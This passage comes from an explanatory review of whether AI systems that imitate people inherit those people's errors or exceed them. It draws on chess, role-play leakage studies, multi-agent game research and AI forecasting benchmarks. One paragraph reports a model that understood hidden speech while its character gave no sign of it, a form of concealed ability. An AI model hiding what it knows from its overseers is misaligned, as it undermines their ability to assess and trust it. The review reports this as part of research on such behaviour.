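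But people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than everyone it learned from, provided that people write mostly about what they know. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. A purchasing department would meet this condition if the buyer who deals with Tom every week wrote most of the emails about him, and colleagues who believe a false rumour rarely mentioned him. If those colleagues wrote most of the emails instead, the model would learn the rumour.

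The researchers also tested questions that no single expert could answer. Suppose Hana knows which steel mill supplies Tom, and a colleague knows that the mill is on strike. Neither knows that Tom is about to run short of steel, but an AI that learned from both could work it out. On these questions, the best model that answered directly got 37% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60%. This is the most direct evidence that imitating several people can produce knowledge that none of them had. However, the questions were about fixed facts, and nobody has shown this for beliefs about what a person will do.

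More voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses methods in which a model answers the same question many times and then trains on the most common answer. If the model initially gives the same wrong answer 75% of the time and produces 32 answers per training round, then under the simplified conditions of the analysis, there is at least a 98% chance that the wrong answer will still be the most common after ten rounds. A model that trains on many questions can sometimes escape this, because what it learns from one question may correct its answer to another.

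### Ability that a model doesn't show

Chess also provides direct evidence that a model trained only to predict people can have more ability than it shows. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in 16 million human games, without giving it the players' ratings. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal values could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same method on an untrained network.

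Karvonen then had the model play Stockfish at its weakest level from positions reached by 20 random moves, and the model won 16.7% of the games. Next, he subtracted the model's average internal values in games by weak players from those in games by strong players, and added a multiple of this difference to the model's internal values as it played. Its win rate rose to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the same change raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

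The model probably predicted weak moves because the random moves looked like the work of weak players. The classifier labelled 99.4% of these games as low-skilled. The model played much better, without further training, when its internal estimate of the players' skill changed. This resembles Yudkowsky's actor who plays someone else's mistakes, though the hidden ability was skill at chess rather than knowledge of another person.

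### Knowledge that slips into the performance

To play a character well, a model also has to keep its own knowledge out of the part, and many models can't. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters in short scenes. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where someone has hidden a mirror. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. To measure guessing, Zhang paired each scene with a second version that differed only in the fact hidden from the character.

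After correction for guessing, the 11 open-weight models used the hidden fact in 67% of replies when the character couldn't understand the speech and in 72% when the character couldn't hear it. Most of them answered correctly when asked what the character could hear and understand. The hidden fact also affected where characters chose to search, so Tom's order book might influence the offers made by an AI imitating Hana if the AI has access to it, even if Hana herself has never seen it.

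Leaks can be subtler than this. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), five models played survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organisations. Two of the models also had to say whether they knew the items, and never claimed to. Yet the models rated real items with a good record higher than invented items with similar names, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. The names themselves might explain some of the gap, and the study had no ratings from real people for comparison.

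Models have the same trouble when they pretend not to know how events turned out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions and found that telling them to use only what people knew before a certain date doesn't reproduce real forecasting. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) describes a similar problem, called *competence leakage*, in models that play young pupils for trainee teachers.

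For an AI Hana, a leak of this kind is a copying error that may cancel an inherited error. Her employer couldn't rely on this, because small changes in the input can start or stop leaks. In one of Zhang's tests, changing only the layout of the scene description raised Gemma 4 31B's use of unheard speech from 0% to 62%.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked the hidden fact. GPT-6 Sol used it in at most 1% of replies, after the same correction for guessing, although it could translate both hidden words in 98% of tests. Anyone who judged the model only by what its character said would have missed that it understood the foreign speech, which is why hidden knowledge also matters for safety.

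## What has multi-agent learning shown about players who model other players?

Hana has to infer Tom's beliefs from his actions, and an AI that copies her has to infer her beliefs the same way. Researchers in *multi-agent learning*, which trains several AI agents in a shared environment, have worked out what such inference requires and measured how much it helps in games. They have also built AIs that copy human players and tested how they perform, which is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of an AI that copies Hana.

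### Beliefs about someone who has beliefs

The theory starts with the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model of one decision-maker who can't see the full state of the world. It specifies the possible states, the available actions and their effects, the possible observations, and the rewards. The decision-maker gives each state a probability, updates the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, including later rewards.

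Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to several agents. In an *interactive POMDP*, each state also includes a model of the other agent, which covers what that agent believes, wants, can see and can do. Hana would hold probabilities for combinations such as "Tom's order book is full, and he thinks I have another supplier". *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives a compact definition:

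IS(l) = S × M(l − 1), and IS(0) = S

Here S is the set of physical states, M(l − 1) is the set of models of the other agent at the level below, and IS(l) is everything an agent at level l has beliefs about. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on.

When Tom replies, Hana works out how likely each candidate Tom was to reply that way and shifts her belief towards the candidates that fit. She then revises what each candidate believes, based on what he has probably seen. Before making her next offer, she also has to work out what it would make Tom think. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out that planning in these models also requires this kind of simulation.

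Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game show with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoffs are 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. A growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. A player who looks only one move ahead should open a door if the chance of a tiger behind it is below 10%, because at 10% the average payoff from opening it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. After one growl from the left, the chance that the tiger is on the right is still 15%, so the player listens again. A second growl from the left lowers this to 3%, so the player opens the right-hand door and gains 6.7 on average.

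In a two-player version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. A level-0 player might assume that each door has a 10% chance of opening in any round. The tiger could then have moved between the two growls, so the risk is 4.7% and opening the door is worth only 4.8. A level-1 player can reason that the other player won't have risked opening a door after hearing only one growl, so the risk is still 3%. The level-1 player can also predict a 74.5% chance (0.85² + 0.15²) that the other player's first two growls will agree and that player will open a door in the third round. After that round, the tiger has probably been moved, so the old growls are of little use for locating it.

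### The cost of each level

Solving an interactive POMDP of depth d, with m candidate models at each level, takes about as much work as solving mᵈ ordinary POMDPs. If Hana considers ten possible Toms, none of whom thinks about her, she has about 10 problems to solve. An AI that considers ten possible Hanas, each with ten possible Toms, has about 100. If each of those Toms also considers ten possible Hanas, the AI has about 1,000. Each problem can be very hard by itself, and when the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every such problem.

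*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces computation by simplifying the other agent. It predicts that agent as if the agent could see the whole situation, so the computation for this prediction grows in proportion to the depth. Depth three then takes about three times as much computation as depth one, instead of 100 times as much. *Interactive POMDP Lite* reports that this works well when the agents can observe accurately. It would work badly in the delivery story, where the answer depends on who had hung up before the plan changed.

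Another way is to stop the recursion early, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an agent that does this may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. If Tom knows that Hana listens for signs that he needs work, he can sound busy when he is idle. A level-1 Hana would be fooled, because the Toms she imagines don't think about her and have no reason to pretend. Adding levels doesn't remove the problem completely. A perfect player would have to model an opponent who is modelling that same player, which leads to a paradox of self-reference like the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

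An imitator may not need to do any of these calculations, but they show what the ideal answer would require. Games can show how much of that calculation is useful.

### Do more levels help?

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had simulated agents with different orders of theory of mind compete in simple games. First-order and second-order agents clearly outscored opponents with less theory of mind, but third-order agents beat second-order ones only narrowly. In rock-paper-scissors this might seem to be a quirk of the rules, since three steps of "but then I should play…" lead back to the original move. But a version with five moves gave similar results. In another game, Limited Bidding, de Weerd and colleagues found that third-order agents scored close to zero against second-order ones, so the extra order gained them almost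 nothing.

Language models that bid in auctions show something similar. In *HARBOR* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its profit rate from 23.5% to 26.2% when it could see its rivals' true preferences. Real bidders would have to guess those preferences, so this is a generous test of first-order reasoning. A second-order version also predicted what its rivals thought of it, so it might bid on property it didn't want to mislead them. Adding this second-order prediction did not always raise its profits.

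An AI Hana may therefore lose little by ignoring the deepest layers. But these are competitive games with simple rules, and extra depth may help more in bargaining, where the two sides share some interests.

### Learning the levels in Hanabi

Deeper reasoning can also cause problems when a system learns each level from the one below. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, tested this in a cooperative card game where players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five stacks in the right order, for up to 25 points. A team that makes three wrong plays scores zero.

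Two bots that train together often invent conventions that a stranger won't know, such as treating any hint about a card's number as an instruction to play that card. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this with level-k reasoning. Their level-0 player chooses moves at random, so the moves carry no hidden messages, and each bot from level 1 to level 5 learns to play well with the level below.

In one version, each level trained for 24 hours and was then frozen while the next level learned to play with it. In the other, all the levels trained at once for 24 hours, so each bot practised with a partner that was still changing. The researchers ran each version five times and paired bots from different runs. They also paired the bots with a clone of human players, trained on 208,974 online games:

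| Level | One after another: with other runs | All at once: with other runs | One after another: with human clone | All at once: with human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 4.55 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 15.67 | 7.64 | 9.95 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 20.67 | 8.80 | 13.38 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 21.05 | 12.33 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 22.14 | 13.03 | 15.86 |

When each level trained separately, a level-5 bot averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 bot it had learned from, but only 17.04 with level-4 bots from other runs. With these unfamiliar partners, it lost all its points in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% with its own partner. In over 90% of the lost games the researchers checked, the bot had expected the play that lost the game to score points. It had learned one partner's habits as though they were part of the game. When the levels trained at the same time, bots scored almost as well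 with unfamiliar level-4 partners (23.16) as with their own (23.47).

Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of partners. A partner that is still learning plays less predictably, so the bot above it meets more situations and can't rely on any one habit. Their best results came from an extra bot that learned to play with all the levels at once. It averaged 23.29 points with its counterparts from other runs and 16.59 with the human clone.

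The scores keep rising up to level 5, unlike in the study by de Weerd and colleagues, but the levels mean something different here. The low levels can barely play, and much of the improvement between levels comes from learning the game itself. A level-5 bot is a network that learned to play with a network that learned to play with another, and so on, so it doesn't necessarily represent five layers of belief.

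If Hana has bought only from Tom, she may assume that suppliers in general share his habits. An AI trained on her emails would also have only Tom to learn from, and could make the same mistake with a new supplier.

### Partners who adapt

A partner's behaviour can also change in response to the AI. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *NestRL* using Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare food together. In their version, a team can make one of three salads, and each player has to supply one of the ingredients. The players can't talk, so each has to work out which salad to make from the other's movements.

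The researchers programmed level-0 players to always follow a fixed plan. Level-1 agents learned to work with these players, and a level-2 agent learned to work with a set of level-1 agents. Partners did not learn while an agent trained with them. A level-1 agent learned to wait to see what its partner was making, and it committed second in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned that such partners follow, so it usually chose a salad immediately, and it committed first in 79.6% of episodes. An agent that has only practised with stubborn partners can get stuck with an adaptable one because each waits for the other, much as Hana and Tom might each wait for the other to name a price.

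Biswas and colleagues also trained several existing systems in both ways, with fixed partners and with adaptive ones. Then they tested all of them with new level-1 partners:

| System | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after nested training |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
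| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every system improved, so the choice of training partners seems to matter more than the design of the network. However, the test favours nested training, because the new partners learned in the same way as the training partners. Agents also need some protection against private conventions to succeed with unfamiliar partners. When both agents trained together without frozen levels, they succeeded in every episode with their own partner but in only 18.75% of episodes with unfamiliar partners.

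A trial with 25 people is stronger evidence because no one had trained them to follow. The level-2 agent completed 79.6% of its episodes with them, compared with 52.0% for PACE. Its success rate rose from one episode to the next within a round, while PACE's stayed flat. People also felt less time pressure with the level-2 agent and rated it more adaptive.

This result is good evidence for training with partners who respond. It doesn't show that the agent represents what people think about it, since it could have learned that going first usually works. The agent also didn't imitate a person, so its success doesn't show whether an AI would learn to lead by copying someone who leads. An AI trained on Hana's records might learn that she often names the first price without learning that she does it because Tom waits for her.

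### Clones of human players, with and without search

The most direct evidence about copies comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They cloned human players in chess, Go, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, then added *search*, in which a program tries out possible moves and estimates how each would turn out. Ordinary search makes a program play better but less like a person. The researchers therefore penalised it for moving away from the clone. For Diplomacy, the program maximises

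expected payoff − λ × KL(new policy, clone's policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of move probabilities. A large λ keeps the program close to the clone, and λ = 0 leaves it free to ignore the clone. For a single decision with known payoffs, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

clone's probability × exp(payoff / λ)

Suppose a clone of Hana makes the high offer, worth 5, 80% of the time and the low offer, worth 7, 20% of the time. With λ = 10, the probability of the low offer rises only to 23%. With λ = 1 it rises to 65%, and with λ = 0.5 to 93%. An offer the clone never makes still has a probability of zero, however much it would earn.

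In chess and Go, the researchers used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a set number of continuations before each move. At each position on the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

where Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, p is the clone's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that position. A large c keeps the search close to the clone. The search uses the same rule for the opponent's turns, so the clone also serves as the model of the opponent.

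For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a set of models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues had introduced in 2020. Each model learned by pure imitation from about 10 million games by players within a narrow range of ratings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that pure imitation predicted people's moves best, and that adding search with the settings of a standard chess engine made predictions much worse. Jacob and colleagues kept the search closer to the clone and found the opposite, using only 50 continuations per move:

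| Players predicted | Clone's accuracy | Best accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The improvements in prediction were small but well beyond the margin of error, except perhaps for the weakest players. Playing strength improved far more. At the settings that best predicted the 1900-rated players and the Go professionals, the program with search scored about 88% against the clone alone in both games. Tying the program less closely to the clone raised this to 94% in chess and 96% in Go, but made its predictions worse than the clone's. This explains how McIlroy-Young and colleagues could find that search made predictions worse. Programs that learn Go without human games show the same pattern more strongly. KataGo, a strong program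 of this kind, matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

The experiments used the version of Diplomacy without talking, in which seven players compete for territory and give their orders at the same time. A player as good as the other six scores 14.3% on average. Against six clones, a program that stayed close to the clone (λ = 0.1) scored 21.1% and still predicted human orders as accurately as the clone. Lowering λ to 0.001 let the program stray further from the clone, and it scored 52.7%, compared with about 46% for unrestricted search.

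So a program that stayed slightly closer to human play did better against human-like players than one that ignored how people play. The search works out orders for all seven players, and λ pulls them all towards the clone. Unrestricted search predicts that the other six will also find their best replies, much as language models predicted that people would pick the better gamble. The program may have scored better because it predicted the others more accurately or because it played more like a human itself, and the comparison can't separate these. In a mixed group of eight kinds of program, the advantage was small, 32.9% to 31.3%.

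### Why are the clones weaker than the people they copy?

Models trained to imitate chess and Go players are weaker than those players, and much of the gap seems to come from not looking ahead. The Maia model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them, even when it almost always plays the move it considers most likely. The exception is bullet chess, where players have too little time to search much and must rely on intuition, so a model that doesn't search does about as well as they do.

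The prediction results support the same conclusion. In ten-minute games between players rated about 1900, search improved the predictions by 1.7 percentage points, but in three-minute games by only 0.8. The gain was also larger for stronger players, who probably plan further ahead. Search therefore makes the clone stronger and also recovers some of what these players were thinking about, though an improvement of one or two points leaves most of their unpredicted moves unexplained.

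Random mistakes are another possible cause, because a clone that samples its moves reproduces them. When the weakest Maia models play only their most likely moves, they seem to beat the players they copy, as the chess models in *Transcendence* do. But random mistakes can't be the whole explanation for the stronger players. Jacob and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.3 for both programs, which removes many unlikely moves, and the chess program with search still scored 86% against the clone.

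The result was different in Hanabi. The human games in the training data had an average score of 15.88. Two clones averaged only 8.81 when they sampled their moves, but 19.72 when they always played their most likely move. So the clones were skilled enough to beat the human average without any search. Sampling lowered their scores severely because a third wrong play loses the team all its points. The clone also mixes the habits of thousands of players, so two clones may sample moves from incompatible conventions, while two people who play a whole game together can settle on one.

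Search also recovered much of this loss. With λ = 10, two sampling players who both used search averaged 15.23, close to the human figure, and predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone, which predicted 64% of them. Unrestricted search predicted only 25%. Playing the likeliest move helped even more than search with λ = 10, so the gain from search doesn't show that look-ahead was missing in Hanabi.

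None of these results separates the effect of predicting other players from the rest of look-ahead. A chess program searches through both its own later moves and its opponent's replies. To separate the two, researchers could let the program plan its own moves in full but replace the predicted replies with crude guesses, then measure how much strength remains. The Diplomacy result comes closer to isolating prediction, because the program looks only one turn ahead and uses that search to evaluate what the other players might do. But a second network estimates how good the resulting positions are, and better estimates could produce some of the gain.

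Because of that second network, the improved players don't only imitate. In Go, for instance, the network was trained on outcomes, learning from who won each game. If an AI Hana also learned which deals turned out well, it might do better than a pure copy for reasons that have little to do with how Hana thinks.

Adding search to a model of a buyer would be harder than adding it to a model of a chess player. In all four games, the clone can stand in for the other players because they come from the same population as the person it copies. A model of how Hana makes offers can't predict how Tom answers them. Her employer would need a separate model of Tom, perhaps trained on his replies, and any mistakes in it would affect every offer the search considers. Without such a model, the AI has to guess the result of Hana's thinking from her emails, which rarely mention the offers she rejected because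 she expected Tom to refuse them.

### When a short program is enough

Some predictions about people can be made without modelling their beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow an agent to model another as a simple routine, such as a fixed set of rules for moving from one state to the next. If Hana's whole theory of Tom is that he gives way after the second refusal, an imitator of Hana needs to learn only that rule.

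Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a predictor on this idea. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model what someone has done so far and asks it to write many short Python programs that would behave the same way. It then gives each program a weight proportional to

prior probability × the product of the probabilities that the program gives to the observed moves

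A program gives probability 1 − ε to the move it predicts and divides ε among the other moves, so one unexpected move doesn't rule the program out. ROTE predicts the next move by a weighted vote of the best programs.

To test ROTE, the researchers asked ten people to move around a grid according to ten simple instructions, such as patrolling clockwise or carrying all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as these observers did, and more accurately than a behaviour-cloned network, a language model that predicted moves directly, and a system that reasoned about beliefs and goals.

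ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but worse when the player was patrolling or pursuing a goal. For human players, the programs worked better when they had to follow a fixed format less strictly, which suggests that people vary even when following a simple rule.

The programs are practical for nested models because they take little compute to run once the language model has written them. They can also be reused. When the researchers moved a scripted character to a new map, ROTE's programs still predicted it better than the other methods did, though less well than on the original map. An imitator could in principle store Hana's rule for Tom as a program and run it inside its model of her, instead of solving a new planning problem for every possible Tom.

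But the experiment favours simple rules, because the players were acting out instructions and had no opponent to outwit. If Tom starts refusing twice because he has noticed that Hana always raises her third offer, a program fitted to his earlier behaviour will fail until it has enough data on the new pattern, whereas Hana might work out the reason after one odd refusal.

Jha and colleagues collected two of the three measurements needed to study inherited errors: what people predicted and what the players then did. They used the human predictions only as a benchmark for ROTE, which learned to predict the players, not the people predicting them. Researchers could train another model to copy the 25 people's predictions, then check whether it repeats their mistakes about patrols and pink blocks.

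## What happens when a system learns from expert forecasters?

Hana never writes down how likely she thinks Tom is to accept an offer, so an AI trained on her emails has to infer it. Forecasting tournaments are easier to study because participants state their probabilities. Many of the events they forecast depend on other people's decisions, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least a hundred military casualties by a certain date. In that example, the forecaster is the planner, the two governments are the third parties, and the outcome is known by the closing date. Researchers can compare the outcome, the expert's forecast and an AI's forecast on the same question.

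The experts in most of these comparisons are *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If Hana gives Tom a 0.4 chance of accepting, she scores 0.36 when he accepts and 0.16 when he refuses. His real chance is 0.7, so over many such offers she averages 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30. A forecaster who said 0.7 would average 0.21, and one who always said 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever Tom did. In general, if p is the true chance,

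average score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the square of the forecaster's error, which is zero only if the forecaster reports the true chance. An AI that copied Hana exactly would also average 0.30. If it put Tom's chance at 0.5, it would average 0.25.

Luck makes up much of a forecaster's score, and answering easy questions can also make a forecaster look good. Scores from different sets of questions can be compared only after correcting for difficulty.

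### How well do forecasters predict other forecasters?

A system that imitates an expert learns to predict the expert's forecast, and some human forecasters have also been asked to predict other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for forecasting on questions that nobody can settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. The method divides good forecasters into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to be careful and honest, the best strategy is to work out the truth.

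To find out whether this costs accuracy, they tried it on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third could win prizes only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the lottery group's average, so lower is better:

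| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error over the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to predict the experts' forecasts came about as close to the truth as people who tried to predict the truth itself, though they did slightly but significantly worse on the second measure. This result favors imitation, provided there are good experts to imitate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the participants were predicting a more skilled group, which gave them a stronger reason to report their honest estimates than predicting equals would have. The participants also had no reason to think they knew something the superforecasters didn't.

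The mathematical model in Karger and colleagues' work shows what happens without those advantages. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best forecast is

f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × the forecast she expects from the others) / (α + π)

If she expects the others to be unbiased, the two estimates agree and she reports what she believes. But if she believes 0.7, expects the others to say 0.4, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being accurate, she reports 0.475. An AI that learns only to match has an α of zero, so it would report 0.4.

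Karger and colleagues also worry that forecasters will ignore private information. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an obscure language has an incentive to disregard it if the other group won't have seen it. They recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. An AI that copies only Hana doesn't have this protection, so it scores better by leaving out whatever she doesn't know about Tom.

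In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that governments didn't adopt, so the study demonstrates the method without testing its accuracy.

### Experts and superforecasters who disagreed about extinction

Forecasters also predicted each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%.

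The organisers can't score forecasts for 2100, so they also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the risk at 0.4%, against 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper infers that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments plausibly ended up with lower estimates.

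A simpler explanation is the false consensus effect. Suppose every participant guessed that the superforecasters' median equalled their own forecast. Someone at 0.4% would miss the true median of 1% by less than a point, while someone at 32% would miss it by 31 points. The less worried participants would look like better judges of others without understanding them any better. In the tournament, participants with strong worries about AI overestimated how much long-run risk others saw in it, which is some direct evidence of this effect.

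So skill at predicting other forecasters is weak evidence of who is right about extinction. Short-run accuracy doesn't help either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked the questions that had come due and found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. An AI that learned from either group would take on that group's view of the other, and these results don't show which group it should copy.

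### Copying forecasts or learning from outcomes

Developers can train an AI forecaster on experts' forecasts or on outcomes. If the experts always say 0.4 when the true chance is 0.7, a system trained on their forecasts settles at 0.4, while one trained on outcomes moves towards 0.7.

Outcomes, however, carry less information per question. Tom's answer is only a yes or a no, and an estimate of his chance of accepting based on n past answers has an average squared error of 0.21/n. Hana's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, so three answers are enough to beat her on average. If she had believed 0.65, her squared error would be only 0.0025, and beating her would take more than 84 answers. Real systems learn from many different questions at once, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show why developers might want both kinds of data. Copying good experts takes less data, but outcomes are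 necessary to correct mistakes the experts share.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) built an early system that searched the news, had language models reason about a question, and averaged their forecasts. They further trained one of the models on written reasoning that had led to a better Brier score than the human crowd's. To keep the model from becoming overconfident, they left out reasoning whose forecast was more than 0.15 away from the crowd's. The system's Brier score was 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149.

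That filter limits how much of a shared mistake the model can learn to correct. If the crowd gives a 0.4 chance to an event whose true chance is 0.7, no training example can contain a forecast above 0.55. Anyone who trains an AI on Hana's better decisions and discards the ones that look unlike her would face the same trade-off.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models without using human reasoning. Each model wrote several forecasts for the same question and learned to prefer whichever came closer to the outcome. Accuracy improved by 7% to 10% over both the original models and control models trained on randomly labelled pairs of forecasts. The comparison with the controls shows that the improvement came from the outcomes, not just from extra practice at writing forecasts. In the team's second paper that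 year, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model of the same size reached a Brier score of about 0.19, close to that of OpenAI's much larger o1. More recently, training on outcomes has made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger commercial models.

These scores come from different questions, so 0.19 isn't evidence that outcome training did worse than Halawi and colleagues' mixture. None of these studies ran a fair comparison, which would train the same model twice on the same questions, once to predict the experts' forecasts and once to predict the outcomes, and then compare the two versions on the questions the experts got wrong.

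### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from templates applied to data series such as share prices, inflation and counts of riots. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. All are about the future, so a model can't have read the answers.

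*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

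The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, on questions that newer systems were never given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems keep improving while the human score they are compared with stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

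Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem by giving bots and ten professional forecasters the same new questions each season. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team of the ten best bots averaged −0.26, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. This means the bots used to give the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did and now give it roughly 0.3% less, a gap far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

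On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that enter bots, now thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that it couldn't compete with them on social and political questions.

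An AI forecaster in late 2026 isn't necessarily worse than the experts, but it is harder to tell whether it reached their level independently of them.

### Do AI forecasters repeat the crowd's mistakes?

On ForecastBench's market questions, most systems can see the market's price when they make a forecast. The price reflects what traders expect, so copying it means copying the traders. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It submitted the exact price in 26 of 122 cases, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of it. On those questions, it must have repeated nearly every mistake the traders made.

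Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a pure copier would score. The benchmark now reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty, so always answering 50% gives about 50 and perfect forecasts give 100. These were the results on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
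| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system from May 2026 | 76.6 |

The ordinary models became much more accurate when they saw the crowd's forecast, but they would have been more accurate still if they had simply repeated it.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the prompt. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Both did better than the price in tests without that correction. Omitting it is reasonable for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

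Even Cassi's system uses the crowd. An earlier version compared its forecast with the market price and let a language model revise the forecast if the two differed a lot. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A system that learned from their forecasts would therefore also learn indirectly from the traders.

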